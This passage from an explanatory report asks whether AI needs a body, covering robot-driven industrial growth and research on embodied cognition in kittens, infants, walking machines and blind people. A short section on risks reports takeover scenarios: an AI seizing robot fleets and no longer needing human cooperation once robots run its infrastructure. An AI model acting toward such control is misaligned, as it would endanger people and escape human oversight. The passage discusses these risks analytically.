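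Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the trial can't show how much they would help. It covered models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours of training on them. A later model that watched through a camera and corrected each movement as it happened would give a different kind of help. The trial also doesn't show what an AI could do if it hired trained technicians instead of novices. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so even the few who succeeded might not have managed on their own.

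### From software to an industrial explosion

An AI would no longer need human workers if robots could build and maintain everything it runs on. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, think that a rapid speed-up in software could lead to this fairly quickly. They call the result an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, divide it into three phases:

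1. AI directs human workers, so that the existing workforce and machines produce more.
2. Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories without human labour.
3. Machines assemble products with atomic precision, which would need technology that doesn't yet exist.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to the first phase, which relies on AI making less experienced workers more productive. Its results are discouraging for the models of 2025, but packing a crate under instruction is much easier than producing a virus.

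*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers for robots that build robots. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI that can do every remote job could also operate machinery, because jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks the machinery is good enough because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

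A $30,000 robot that replaces someone earning $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, and it leaves out electricity, repairs and computing. At a quarter of the speed, it would need about 24 weeks.

Cheap robot labour would then change how the economy grows. Building twice as many factories today would achieve little, because there would be nobody to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could make their own workers, nearly all output could go into further growth. If a group of mines, power plants and factories could build a complete copy of itself in a year, and each copy could do the same, there would be two groups after one year and 1,024 after ten.

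Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, and records of the equipment they own, to estimate how long the copying would take. He calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months. This growth requires no new inventions, so it wouldn't matter if good research ideas became harder to find.

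The explosion would start slowly, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to take about four years. In the meantime, factories might employ more people.

Binder answers several objections. If one task in twenty could not be automated, everyone who had lost a job elsewhere could do that task, and output could still grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if most people can learn the remaining task. Retraining them to repair chip-making equipment, for example, could take years. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out, though, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Binder also thinks a country that banned the robots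 would fall so far behind that some government would always allow them. The industrial tables do not support this political guess, and they leave out much of what delays building today, such as disputes over planning permission.

The more basic doubt is whether robots will be skilled enough. Current general-purpose models are much better at planning a physical job than at grasping things, so AI could automate most office work well before it can run a machine shop. Binder doesn't claim otherwise, since he thinks current systems are far from able to do every remote job. He makes a good case that materials and equipment wouldn't prevent very fast growth if robots could do all the work, but his calculation gives no evidence about when they will be able to.

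### The risks that robots would add

If capable robots could run an AI's power stations and chip factories without human workers, the AI would have one less reason to keep people alive or cooperate with them. An intruder can already use a hacked computer to leak files or shut down a pump, and with a hacked robot they could also pick something up and carry it out of the building. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies might put their systems in charge of robot fleets, so the AI wouldn't need to hack them. They add that the longer AI takes to become dangerous, the more robots will be available for it to take over.

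Other risks arise even if the AI obeys people. Binder points out that an automated economy could produce weapons without defence workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this industrial race, and whether one could win it after losing the race to AGI.

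Binder also worries about the effects within countries. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. He compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore the population. AI that replaced only office workers would reduce the tax collected on wages, but a government would still need people to grow food, supply electricity and serve in its army.

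## How does biological intelligence depend on a body?

A sufficiently intelligent AI without a body could do a great deal through people and machines. Critics of the software-first view doubt that an AI could become that intelligent without a body, because every known general intelligence developed in one. People use this observation to support three different claims.

- The historical claim is that bodies shaped brains in the course of evolution.
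- The causal claim is that an animal has to act on its surroundings for its mind to develop normally.
- The constitutive claim is that bodily processes are part of thinking itself, and not just something that once helped to produce it.

A violinist depends on the medieval fiddles from which her instrument descends, on years of lessons, and on her bow, but of these only the bow has to be present when she plays. Similarly, a brain could owe its structure to a long history of evolution in moving bodies, and its skills to a childhood spent crawling, yet still think without any help from the body. Only the constitutive claim, which holds that thinking itself depends on the body, rules this out.

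Embodied cognition is a family of theories in which thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world, not just on the brain. A fairly mild example is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones. For example, people speak of prices rising because a pile gets taller when someone adds to it. Enactive theories are more radical and treat the mind as something the whole organism does. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that even a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. Researchers often group these theories as "4E" cognition (embodied, embedded, extended and enactive), which makes it easy to cite evidence for a mild theory in support of a radical one.

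### Brains and movement

Plants sense light, fight off infections and compete with their neighbours, all without nerve cells. Nearly all animals have nerve cells, and a popular explanation is that animals move. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás illustrates this in *I of the Vortex* (2001) with the sea squirt. Its larva swims with the help of a tiny brain. It then attaches itself to a rock, absorbs most of that brain, and spends the rest of its life filtering food from the water.

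Physics helps explain why movement calls for nerves. An animal that swims by bending its body has to contract the muscles on one side while relaxing those on the other. A diffusing chemical is too slow to coordinate this, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule takes about eight minutes to diffuse one millimetre through water, and about 14 hours to diffuse one centimetre. A nerve impulse moving at a modest one metre per second covers the centimetre in a hundredth of a second.

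The sea squirt is an imperfect example, because the adult grows a new cluster of nerve cells and uses it to control its body. Some animals also move without nerves. *Trichoplax*, a flat animal at most a few millimetres across, glides over surfaces on tiny beating hairs. Gáspár Jékely, Fred Keijzer and Peter Godfrey-Smith argue in *An Option Space for Early Neural Evolution* (2015) that early nervous systems may also have coordinated processes inside the animal, such as digestion and growth. This complicates the story about movement but not the historical claim, because digestion and growth are also bodily processes.

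Human reasoning evolved late, and evolution usually modifies what already exists. Reading is the clearest case of such reuse. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for a brain area for reading to evolve, yet literate people all use roughly the same patch of the left visual cortex to recognise written words. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen think that learning to read takes over tissue that evolved to recognise other shapes.

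Something similar may happen in abstract thought. In *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Gridlike Code*, Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens (2016) had people learn about cartoon birds whose necks and legs varied in length. Each bird can be placed on an imaginary map, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. While participants pictured one bird changing into another, brain scans picked up a six-fold pattern resembling the one produced by grid cells, which help an animal keep track of where it is. The brain seems to treat changes in neck and leg length somewhat like movement through physical space. But the scans measure blood flow, not the activity of single cells, so the evidence for grid cells is indirect.

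Body parts and brain circuits that evolved for one function can take on another that doesn't depend on the first. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or helped them attract mates, before any animal used them to fly. Likewise, a person can compare two birds while lying still, even if the circuits involved first evolved for finding the way home. The evolutionary evidence therefore supports the historical claim well but leaves the other two open.

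### Twenty kittens on a carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on the causal claim, *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They tested whether a young animal learns to use its eyes just by seeing things change or has to cause the changes by moving.

Researchers took ten pairs of kittens and raised most of them in the dark for the first 8 to 12 weeks. They then put each pair on a kind of carousel inside a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small gondola with its feet off the floor, and gears and bars copied the walking kitten's movements to the gondola. Both kittens saw the stripes move in nearly the same way, but only the walking kitten caused that motion by its own movements.

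Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly under one half and what looked like a steep drop under the other. Each kitten stood on a raised board across the middle and could step down on either side. All ten active kittens chose the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the passive ones went to each side about equally often. The passive kittens also didn't stretch out their paws when lowered towards a table or blink at an approaching object. After two days of running free in a lit room, they behaved normally.

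The carousel experiment was one of a long series of studies, which *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews. In one, adults looked at their hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it. In another, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair.

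Held proposed that the brain learns by matching its commands to their results. When a kitten turns its head to the left, the scene slides to the right, and after enough turns the kitten's brain can predict one from the other. A passenger kitten sees the scene slide but has no command to match it to.

Hein, Held and a colleague later ran a version in which each kitten was its own comparison. One eye was open while the kitten walked and the other while it rode. The kitten avoided the cliff only when it used the eye that had been open during walking. This makes it unlikely that the passengers in the original experiment had simply become too timid or sluggish to respond to what they saw.

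Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, and some suspected that the passengers had been bored. Richard Walk and colleagues raised kittens that couldn't walk around but had something to hold their attention. Some watched toy cars race along a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them didn't. Boredom could even explain the result from testing one eye at a time, because the eye used for riding was open only during the dull part of the day.

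Another difficulty is that the kittens' behaviour doesn't show what they saw. As *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out, the passengers may have had the same visual experience as the walkers but no chance to connect it to moving their legs. Their recovery in two days fits this reading, since that is a short time to learn to see depth from nothing.

Bermejo and colleagues also question the line between "active" and "passive", because a kitten watching toy cars couldn't walk but could turn its head and follow what interested it. They separate three roles that activity might have in learning to perceive: it might merely help, be causally necessary, or be part of the learning process itself. Walking seems only to help. Some lesser activity, such as looking around and attending, may well be necessary, but no kitten in these experiments went entirely without it.

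The kitten results therefore support a weaker causal claim than Held's, namely that an animal needs to engage with what it sees, and that moving under its own power is one good way to get it to do so.

### Crawling and the edge of the bed

Researchers can't raise babies in the dark, but they can compare babies who start crawling at different ages, and they can lend babies vehicles to move around in. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) review several decades of such work in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*. Mothers report that babies who have just started to crawl would fall off a bed or down a staircase if nobody stopped them. Two to four weeks later, the babies avoid the edge.

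Babies can see the drop well before they become wary of it. When experimenters lower six-month-olds who can't yet crawl towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, the babies put out their arms to meet the surface. They don't do this over the deep side, and they land happily on their bellies on the glass. Falls don't explain the later wariness either, since babies who have fallen more are hardly more cautious, if at all.

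Experience of moving about seems to matter. *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, a 1992 report on four studies, found that among babies of the same age, those with more of this experience were warier of heights. Time in a wheeled baby walker had a similar effect, and a baby whose disability delayed crawling showed no wariness until able to move about.

Babies who crawl early may differ in other ways, so the best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, Audun Dahl and colleagues took babies who couldn't crawl and gave some of them a small motorised cart to drive by pulling a joystick. When the experimenters later lowered the babies towards the glass, being over the deep side rather than the shallow side raised the drivers' heart rates more than the other babies'.

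Anderson and colleagues attribute the effect to the way vision helps people keep their balance. As someone moves forward, the surroundings stream past at the edges of their view, and the brain uses this streaming to judge the body's motion. (This is why a passenger in a stationary train can feel that it is moving when the next train pulls out.) A baby in someone's arms may face any direction, so the streaming has no regular relation to where the baby is going. A baby who crawls or drives mostly looks ahead, and learns to rely on the streaming. At the brink of a drop, the nearest surfaces are far away, so the streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady.

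They tested this with a small room whose side walls could slide while the baby sat still. Babies who swayed more when the walls moved were more likely to avoid the deep side of the cliff. In the cart experiment, the babies who drove were warier only to the extent that they had become more sensitive to the moving walls.

Karen Adolph, a psychologist who studies how infants learn to move, and her colleagues doubt that the babies are afraid. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that researchers have confused avoiding a drop with fearing it, and that babies stay back because they perceive what their bodies can and can't do. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, extend the criticism to claims that infants fear snakes, spiders and strangers.

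The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when a baby learns to walk. A general fear of heights should carry over from crawling. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, tested this on a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch the babies. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to go over dangerous drops, but babies of the same age who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. Apparently they had to learn from scratch what was safe on two feet. This counts against a general fear, though a baby still struggling to stay upright may also have little attention left for the floor.

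Moving around also seems to help babies remember where things are. If an experimenter hides a toy under one cloth several times and then, in full view, hides it under another, babies of eight or nine months often keep looking under the first. In one study of babies aged eight and a half months, 76% of those who had been crawling or using a walker for at least nine weeks looked in the right place after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those who couldn't yet get around. Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't get around. The researchers suggest that belly crawling takes so much effort that a baby notices little else. If so, moving helps when it lets an animal attend to its surroundings, as the bored kittens also suggest.

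Both sides of the dispute about fear agree that babies learn about drops by moving around, so this research supports the causal claim. It also limits that claim, because Anderson and colleagues found some wariness in babies who had never moved by themselves. They conclude that locomotion is the usual route to wariness but not the only one. Children born without limbs would be a stricter test. The cart experiment also suggests that the movement needn't come from the baby's own arms and legs, as long as the baby controls it.

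### A machine that walks without a controller

Besides shaping and training the brain, a body can take over some of the control of movement, as walking machines show. In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an engineer at Simon Fraser University in Canada, built a pair of legs that could walk down a ramp with nothing controlling their gait. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine with stiff legs about half a metre long, a hinge at the hip, curved feet and no torso. The outer leg was double, which kept the machine from toppling sideways.

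After a push from a person's hand, a step goes like this:

1. The machine's weight rests on one leg, which tips forward over its foot like an upside-down pendulum.
2. The other leg swings forward from the hip like an ordinary pendulum.
3. The swinging foot hits the ground. The impact uses up some of the machine's energy, and the legs swap roles.
4. Because of the slope, the machine is now slightly lower than it was a step earlier, and the descent has made up for the lost energy.

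The machine walked at 0.46 metres per second down a 2.5% slope, which drops 2.5 centimetres for every metre. Tiny motors lifted each foot slightly so it wouldn't scuff the ground. They wasted about 3 joules per step, some fifteen times the energy used for the walking itself, but gravity and inertia alone produced the gait. In 2001, Collins, Wisse and Ruina's *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* presented a passive walker that could bend its knees and was free to tip sideways as well as forwards.

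The legs also correct their own errors. McGeer explains this with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls downhill on its spokes. Let $E_k$ be the wheel's energy of motion at the start of step $k$, $G$ the energy it gains by moving downhill during a step, and $r$ the fraction that survives each impact. Then

$$E_{k+1} = r\,(E_k + G)$$

The wheel rolls steadily when its energy is the same at the start of every step, which happens at $E^{*} = rG/(1-r)$. Subtracting this steady value from both sides gives

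$$E_{k+1} - E^{*} = r\,(E_k - E^{*})$$

Since $r$ is less than 1, any error shrinks with every step. A wheel loses more energy when it hits the ground if it is rolling too fast, and less if it is rolling too slowly. McGeer calculated that a small error in his walker's speed would shrink to about 70% of its size at each step, so only about a sixth of it would be left after five. The walker corrects its speed without the sensor, program and motor that an engineer would normally use to measure the speed, compare it with a target and make up the difference.

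The machine also fails easily. A little friction in the hip is enough to stop it walking, and moving the weight of the legs by a few millimetres noticeably changes how it feels to the person launching it. McGeer estimated that such machines can typically withstand a quarter of the push that would topple one with its legs locked in place. They can't climb, turn to avoid a chair or decide to stop. *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still* describes a later design that stays up only while it is moving.

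A passive body is more useful when a controller builds on it. In *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker*, Russ Tedrake, the roboticist who defended specialist robot firms earlier in this report, and his colleagues added motors to a passive walker. Controlling it was hard in theory because the robot could move in several ways that no motor directly controlled. In practice, its mechanical design made it relatively easy to write controllers that let it walk on flat ground and even up a gentle slope.

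Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist at the University of Zurich, drew a general principle from such cases. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), he and Josh Bongard argue that a body's shape and materials can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do, which Pfeifer calls morphological computation. Soft fingertips, for example, mould to the shape of a cup, so the brain doesn't have to calculate the exact position of each finger. Springy tendons absorb the shock of a landing before any signal could reach the brain and return. On this view, how sophisticated a controller has to be depends on the body it controls.

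"Computation" may be the wrong word for this. Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann argue in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) that in most of the standard examples, the body makes control or perception easier but doesn't compute anything. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl doesn't compute where the lowest point is. They reserve the term for rare cases in which engineers use a body's movements to process information.

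The walker supports a constitutive claim about movement, because part of what keeps a walking animal upright and on pace happens in its legs as it walks. It supports a constitutive claim about *thinking* only if walking counts as a form of thinking. People who define intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour, as Fellous and colleagues do, can reasonably count it. But the walker provides no evidence about planning a journey, which depends on places the legs aren't touching.

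### Does "kick" use the leg?

Language would be much better evidence that thought depends on the body. Some embodied theories hold that people understand a sentence about throwing a ball partly by using the motor system that controls throwing, without moving the arm. If so, the systems that control the body are part of thought even when someone is sitting still and reading.

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer "yes" by moving a hand towards or away from the body. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed the pen to Art". People answered faster when the two directions matched. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. Glenberg and Kaschak inferred that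 understanding the sentence had prepared the matching movement. Their result, called the action-sentence compatibility effect, became standard evidence for embodied cognition.

Eighteen laboratories then tried to reproduce it, as Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) report in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team fixed its methods in advance and decided that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. Participants held down a key while listening to the sentences, and a coloured square showed them which way to move if the sentence made sense. After exclusions, 1,278 people remained.

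None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. The table shows how long the native English speakers took, on average, to lift their finger from the key.

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

If the effect were real, the two matching combinations (top left and bottom right) should be faster than the other two, but both pairs average 1,935 milliseconds.

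The effect still has defenders. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper from 2023, observes that the results from almost every laboratory have two peaks. Some participants were faster when the directions matched and others were slower, so the average of zero could hide two opposite effects. The paper also attributes that average to the complicated procedure, in which people had to listen, decide whether to respond and check the colour of the square. That may be right, but the original theory predicted that matching would help. If matching can either help or hinder, researchers have to predict in advance which people it will help, or almost any result would fit the theory.

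Even a reliable effect might not show that people simulate what a whole sentence describes. In the original sentences, the words that reveal the direction often come last, as in "to you" or "to Andy". *Sentence-based mental simulations*, a 2022 paper, suggests that people may be reacting only to those words, just before they move. In 2025, *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* called the effect unstable, particularly for sentences about other people.

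Morey and colleagues warn against dismissing embodied language on the basis of one failed method, because there is other evidence, some of it from brain scans. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller found that reading words like "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas close to, or overlapping with, those active when people moved the tongue, fingers or feet.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza accept such findings, but argue in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis* (2008) that the activity might be a consequence of understanding the word and not part of it. A dog that has learned that a bell means food salivates when it hears the bell, but the salivation plays no part in its hearing. Similarly, a person might understand "kick" through a concept that is neither visual nor motor, and activity might then spread to the brain areas that control the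 leg because they have often been active at the same time as the concept. A scan would show activity in the leg area under either explanation.

To separate the two readings, researchers have to find out what happens to understanding when the motor system fails. Mahon and Caramazza point to people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement that often follows a stroke. Some of them can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one and explain what it is for. If the ability to hammer were an essential part of the concept, losing that ability should damage the concept. Mahon and Caramazza still think motor activity enriches an abstract concept and connects it to a particular occasion, so someone who had lost it would understand "hammer" a little less fully.

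An embodied theorist can reply that the tests for apraxia are coarse and could miss a subtle loss of meaning. But this reply weakens the theory, because it means accepting that most of the concept survives without the motor system. So far, research on language shows that words and movements are linked in the brain, as one would expect if people learn many words while doing what the words describe. This link fits the causal claim, but neither the failed replication nor the scans give good support to the constitutive claim.

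### Staying alive

The arguments so far concern the body as a thing that moves. It is also a thing that can die. A person's temperature, blood sugar, oxygen and salt all have to stay within narrow limits, and the body works constantly to keep them there, a process that physiologists call homeostasis. Several thinkers believe that minds grow out of this work. Their shared argument has four steps:

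1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps repairing and regulating itself.
2. Events therefore matter to it, because they can help it to continue or bring it to an end.
3. In animals with complex nervous systems, feelings such as hunger, pain and comfort register how this is going.
4. Feelings move the animal to act, and its perception, memory and reasoning developed in the service of such action.

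In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson discusses bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar is food only for something that has to eat, so the bacteria's need gives it a meaning that is not in its chemistry. Thompson sees this as a minimal form of what minds do and concludes that life and mind are continuous.

A thermostat also regulates something, yet nobody thinks that the temperature matters to it. Thompson answers this objection by arguing that a thermostat doesn't depend on its own success. It remains a thermostat if the room freezes, whereas a bacterium that fails to feed falls apart. This is a real difference, but it is much harder to say whether it is enough to make a bacterium even slightly mental, and no experiment seems likely to settle that question.

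In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list the options in a situation and their likely results. But he felt very little, could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Damasio concluded that bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, normally mark some options as bad before a person has reasoned about them.

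He and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game. Players draw from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. In a 1997 report, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. Patients with damage like Elliot's showed no such reaction and kept choosing from the bad decks.

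Later results weakened the case that the body plays a part in this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose well, so they may not have needed a bodily hint. Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) gave the game to people with spinal injuries high in the neck, whose brains receive much less feedback from the body, and found no clear impairment. Damasio can reply that the brain can imitate a bodily reaction internally, which he had allowed for from the start. But if the imitation works just as well, the body isn't needed at the moment of decision.

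Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives the most detailed account of how intelligence might depend on a body. In *Being You* (2021), he argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to control the body. For example, a runner's heart speeds up before a race because the brain anticipates what the muscles will need. Seth proposes that emotions and moods are how we experience these predictions about the body, and that our sense of self is built on them.

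All of this is mainly an argument about feeling, which is different from intelligence. Intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems and reach goals, while consciousness is having experiences at all. Seth separates the two and thinks consciousness has more to do with being alive than with being clever. Elliot's case makes the argument hard to extend to intelligence, because he kept the abilities that intelligence tests measure after losing much of his emotional life. He did lose the ability to care about one outcome more than another and to choose accordingly.

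Even if all feeling comes from self-maintenance, a system with nothing at stake could still be good at solving problems. A chess program has no interest in winning and still beats every human player. Such a system might lack its own reason to do one thing rather than another, but people supply that reason for the chess program by defining what counts as a win.

The argument from self-maintenance is a serious case for the constitutive claim about feeling, although much of it is philosophical and experiments on bodily signals have had mixed results. For intelligence, it supports the historical claim, because it explains why animals evolved to solve the problems they do. Motivation is an intermediate case. An animal gets its goals from its body's needs, but once it has a goal, its reasoning about how to reach it may not depend on the body.

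## How much of what people know comes through their own senses and movement?

Experiments with crawling babies test how one kind of experience affects one kind of learning, but provide little evidence of how much an adult would know without a particular sense or limb. People born without one are better evidence, and most of them manage so well that the missing sense or limb can seem unimportant. Some researchers instead count the data that reach a child's brain, and by that measure the senses look indispensable.

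### Colour without sight

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the philosopher John Locke described a blind man who studied hard to learn what colours were and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that no description could have helped him, because simple ideas such as colours come only through the senses.

People born blind know a good deal about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many can say red is closer to orange than to green, and know that colours form a circle. Armin Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how alike pairs of named colours were, then turned the ratings into maps on which similar colours lie close together. The blind people's maps resembled those of the sighted but varied more from person to person.

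Blind people even share some associations that anyone is unlikely to have taught them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. People can apparently learn part of this association through language, and seeing the colours seems to strengthen it.

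In 2021 the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues tested what blind and sighted adults know about the colours of particular objects and how they reason about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, while two cars might well differ. They also reasoned similarly about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

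Locke expected blind people to be able to memorise colour facts without understanding them. Bedny's results are closer to the reverse, since the blind participants understood what colour is for but had gaps in their knowledge of the facts. Blind people also seem to make less use of the colour facts they know. In an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues, which *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* summarises, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

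None of this fully answers Locke, who could still say that a person can know every fact about red, and reason well about it, without knowing what it looks like.

### Bats, bears and bananas

A 2019 study by Bedny's group suggests that blind people's knowledge of what animals look like doesn't come simply from remembering what sighted people tell them. Twenty people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. Instead, blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour. They agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything else.

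The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they thought bats had the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This explains the trouble with colour, because people can't work out that a flamingo is pink from knowing that it is a bird.

Inference misses some finer details. Blind and sighted people both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people differed from sighted people more when judging how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than when judging two places, such as a swamp and a bay. Even so, the blind participants' brains had specialised for living things.

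The gaps between blind and sighted people are smaller for things they can pick up. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants conveyed words with silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects that fit in the hand. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, but sighted participants were more likely to then outline its shape.

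Blind children also use touch to give meaning to words that seem to be about sight. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind girl called Kelli. When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, but Kelli kept her head still and reached up with her hands. When told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could look, she felt it all over. She had learned from other people that looking is a way of finding things out, and she applied the word to her own way of finding things out.

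Blindness slows the start of language, but there is no sign of a lasting deficit. In a more recent study, blind toddlers were on average about half a year behind sighted ones in the number of words they used, with wide variation. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, blind adults may even be better than sighted ones at understanding very complicated sentences, perhaps because the visual part of their brain helps process language, or because they have had to rely more on words.

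### Recognising an action you can't perform

Watching a friend pour tea activates some of the brain areas that the viewer would use to pour it. According to motor theories of perception, people recognise actions through this kind of silent imitation. These theories are hard to test in most people, because anyone who has seen a lot of pouring has usually done some too.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (2016) reports that these people recognised, anticipated and remembered hand actions as well as other people did. They had never controlled such movements, so they can't have done this by imitating them.

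A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, confirmed that people born without arms recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else. But it also corrected the earlier conclusion by finding that they were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions when the display was reduced to a few moving dots at the joints. Having performed an action seems to help people recognise it when the picture is poor.

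Another of these studies undermines a widely used sign that people are imagining movement. People take longer to say whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the position would be awkward for their own hand, and researchers had concluded from this that people answer by mentally moving that hand. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms, and without phantom sensations of them, who was as fast and accurate as other people and was slowed by the same awkward positions. He may have learned how arms can bend by watching others.

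*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found a similar result for faces. Some people with facial paralysis from birth recognised expressions efficiently, even though they had never been able to make them. According to the paper, this proves only that recognition can work without imitation. Other people may still use imitation, and people with the paralysis may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate.

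### Children who never walk

The research on crawling suggested that moving around helps babies remember where things are. Spinal muscular atrophy allows a stricter test because it weakens the muscles but largely spares the brain. Children with the intermediate form can sit but never walk unaided. Cerebral palsy is much harder to interpret because the injury that affects a child's movement may also affect thinking directly.

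James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer found in 2002 that young children with this muscle-weakening condition searched for hidden objects about as well as healthy children. With Maya Hickmann, they later found that these children's language about space was also developing normally. In one search task, the children with weak muscles did better than healthy toddlers, who tended to reach too hastily for the wrong place. The healthy toddlers improved when the experimenters put weights on their arms.

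A child can apparently learn to understand a language without ever speaking it. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who understood complicated English sentences but had never been able to speak because he couldn't control the necessary muscles.

These findings fit Anderson and colleagues' conclusion that moving about is the usual way to develop certain abilities, but not the only way. However, the studies are small, and the children were far from passive. They could see, hear, choose what to look at and use their hands to some extent, and adults carried or wheeled them around. Similarly, people born without arms often become skilled with their feet, so they know what it is to grasp a cup.

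### Helen Keller and the students from Zagorsk

Helen Keller, the American writer whose education Turing cited, lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Both sides of the debate about whether AI needs a body still use her as an example.

*What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, by Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, describes a 2021 exchange about whether language can make up for missing senses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argued that it can, and offered Helen Keller's education as evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the same case as evidence that understanding language requires sensory experience and a body.

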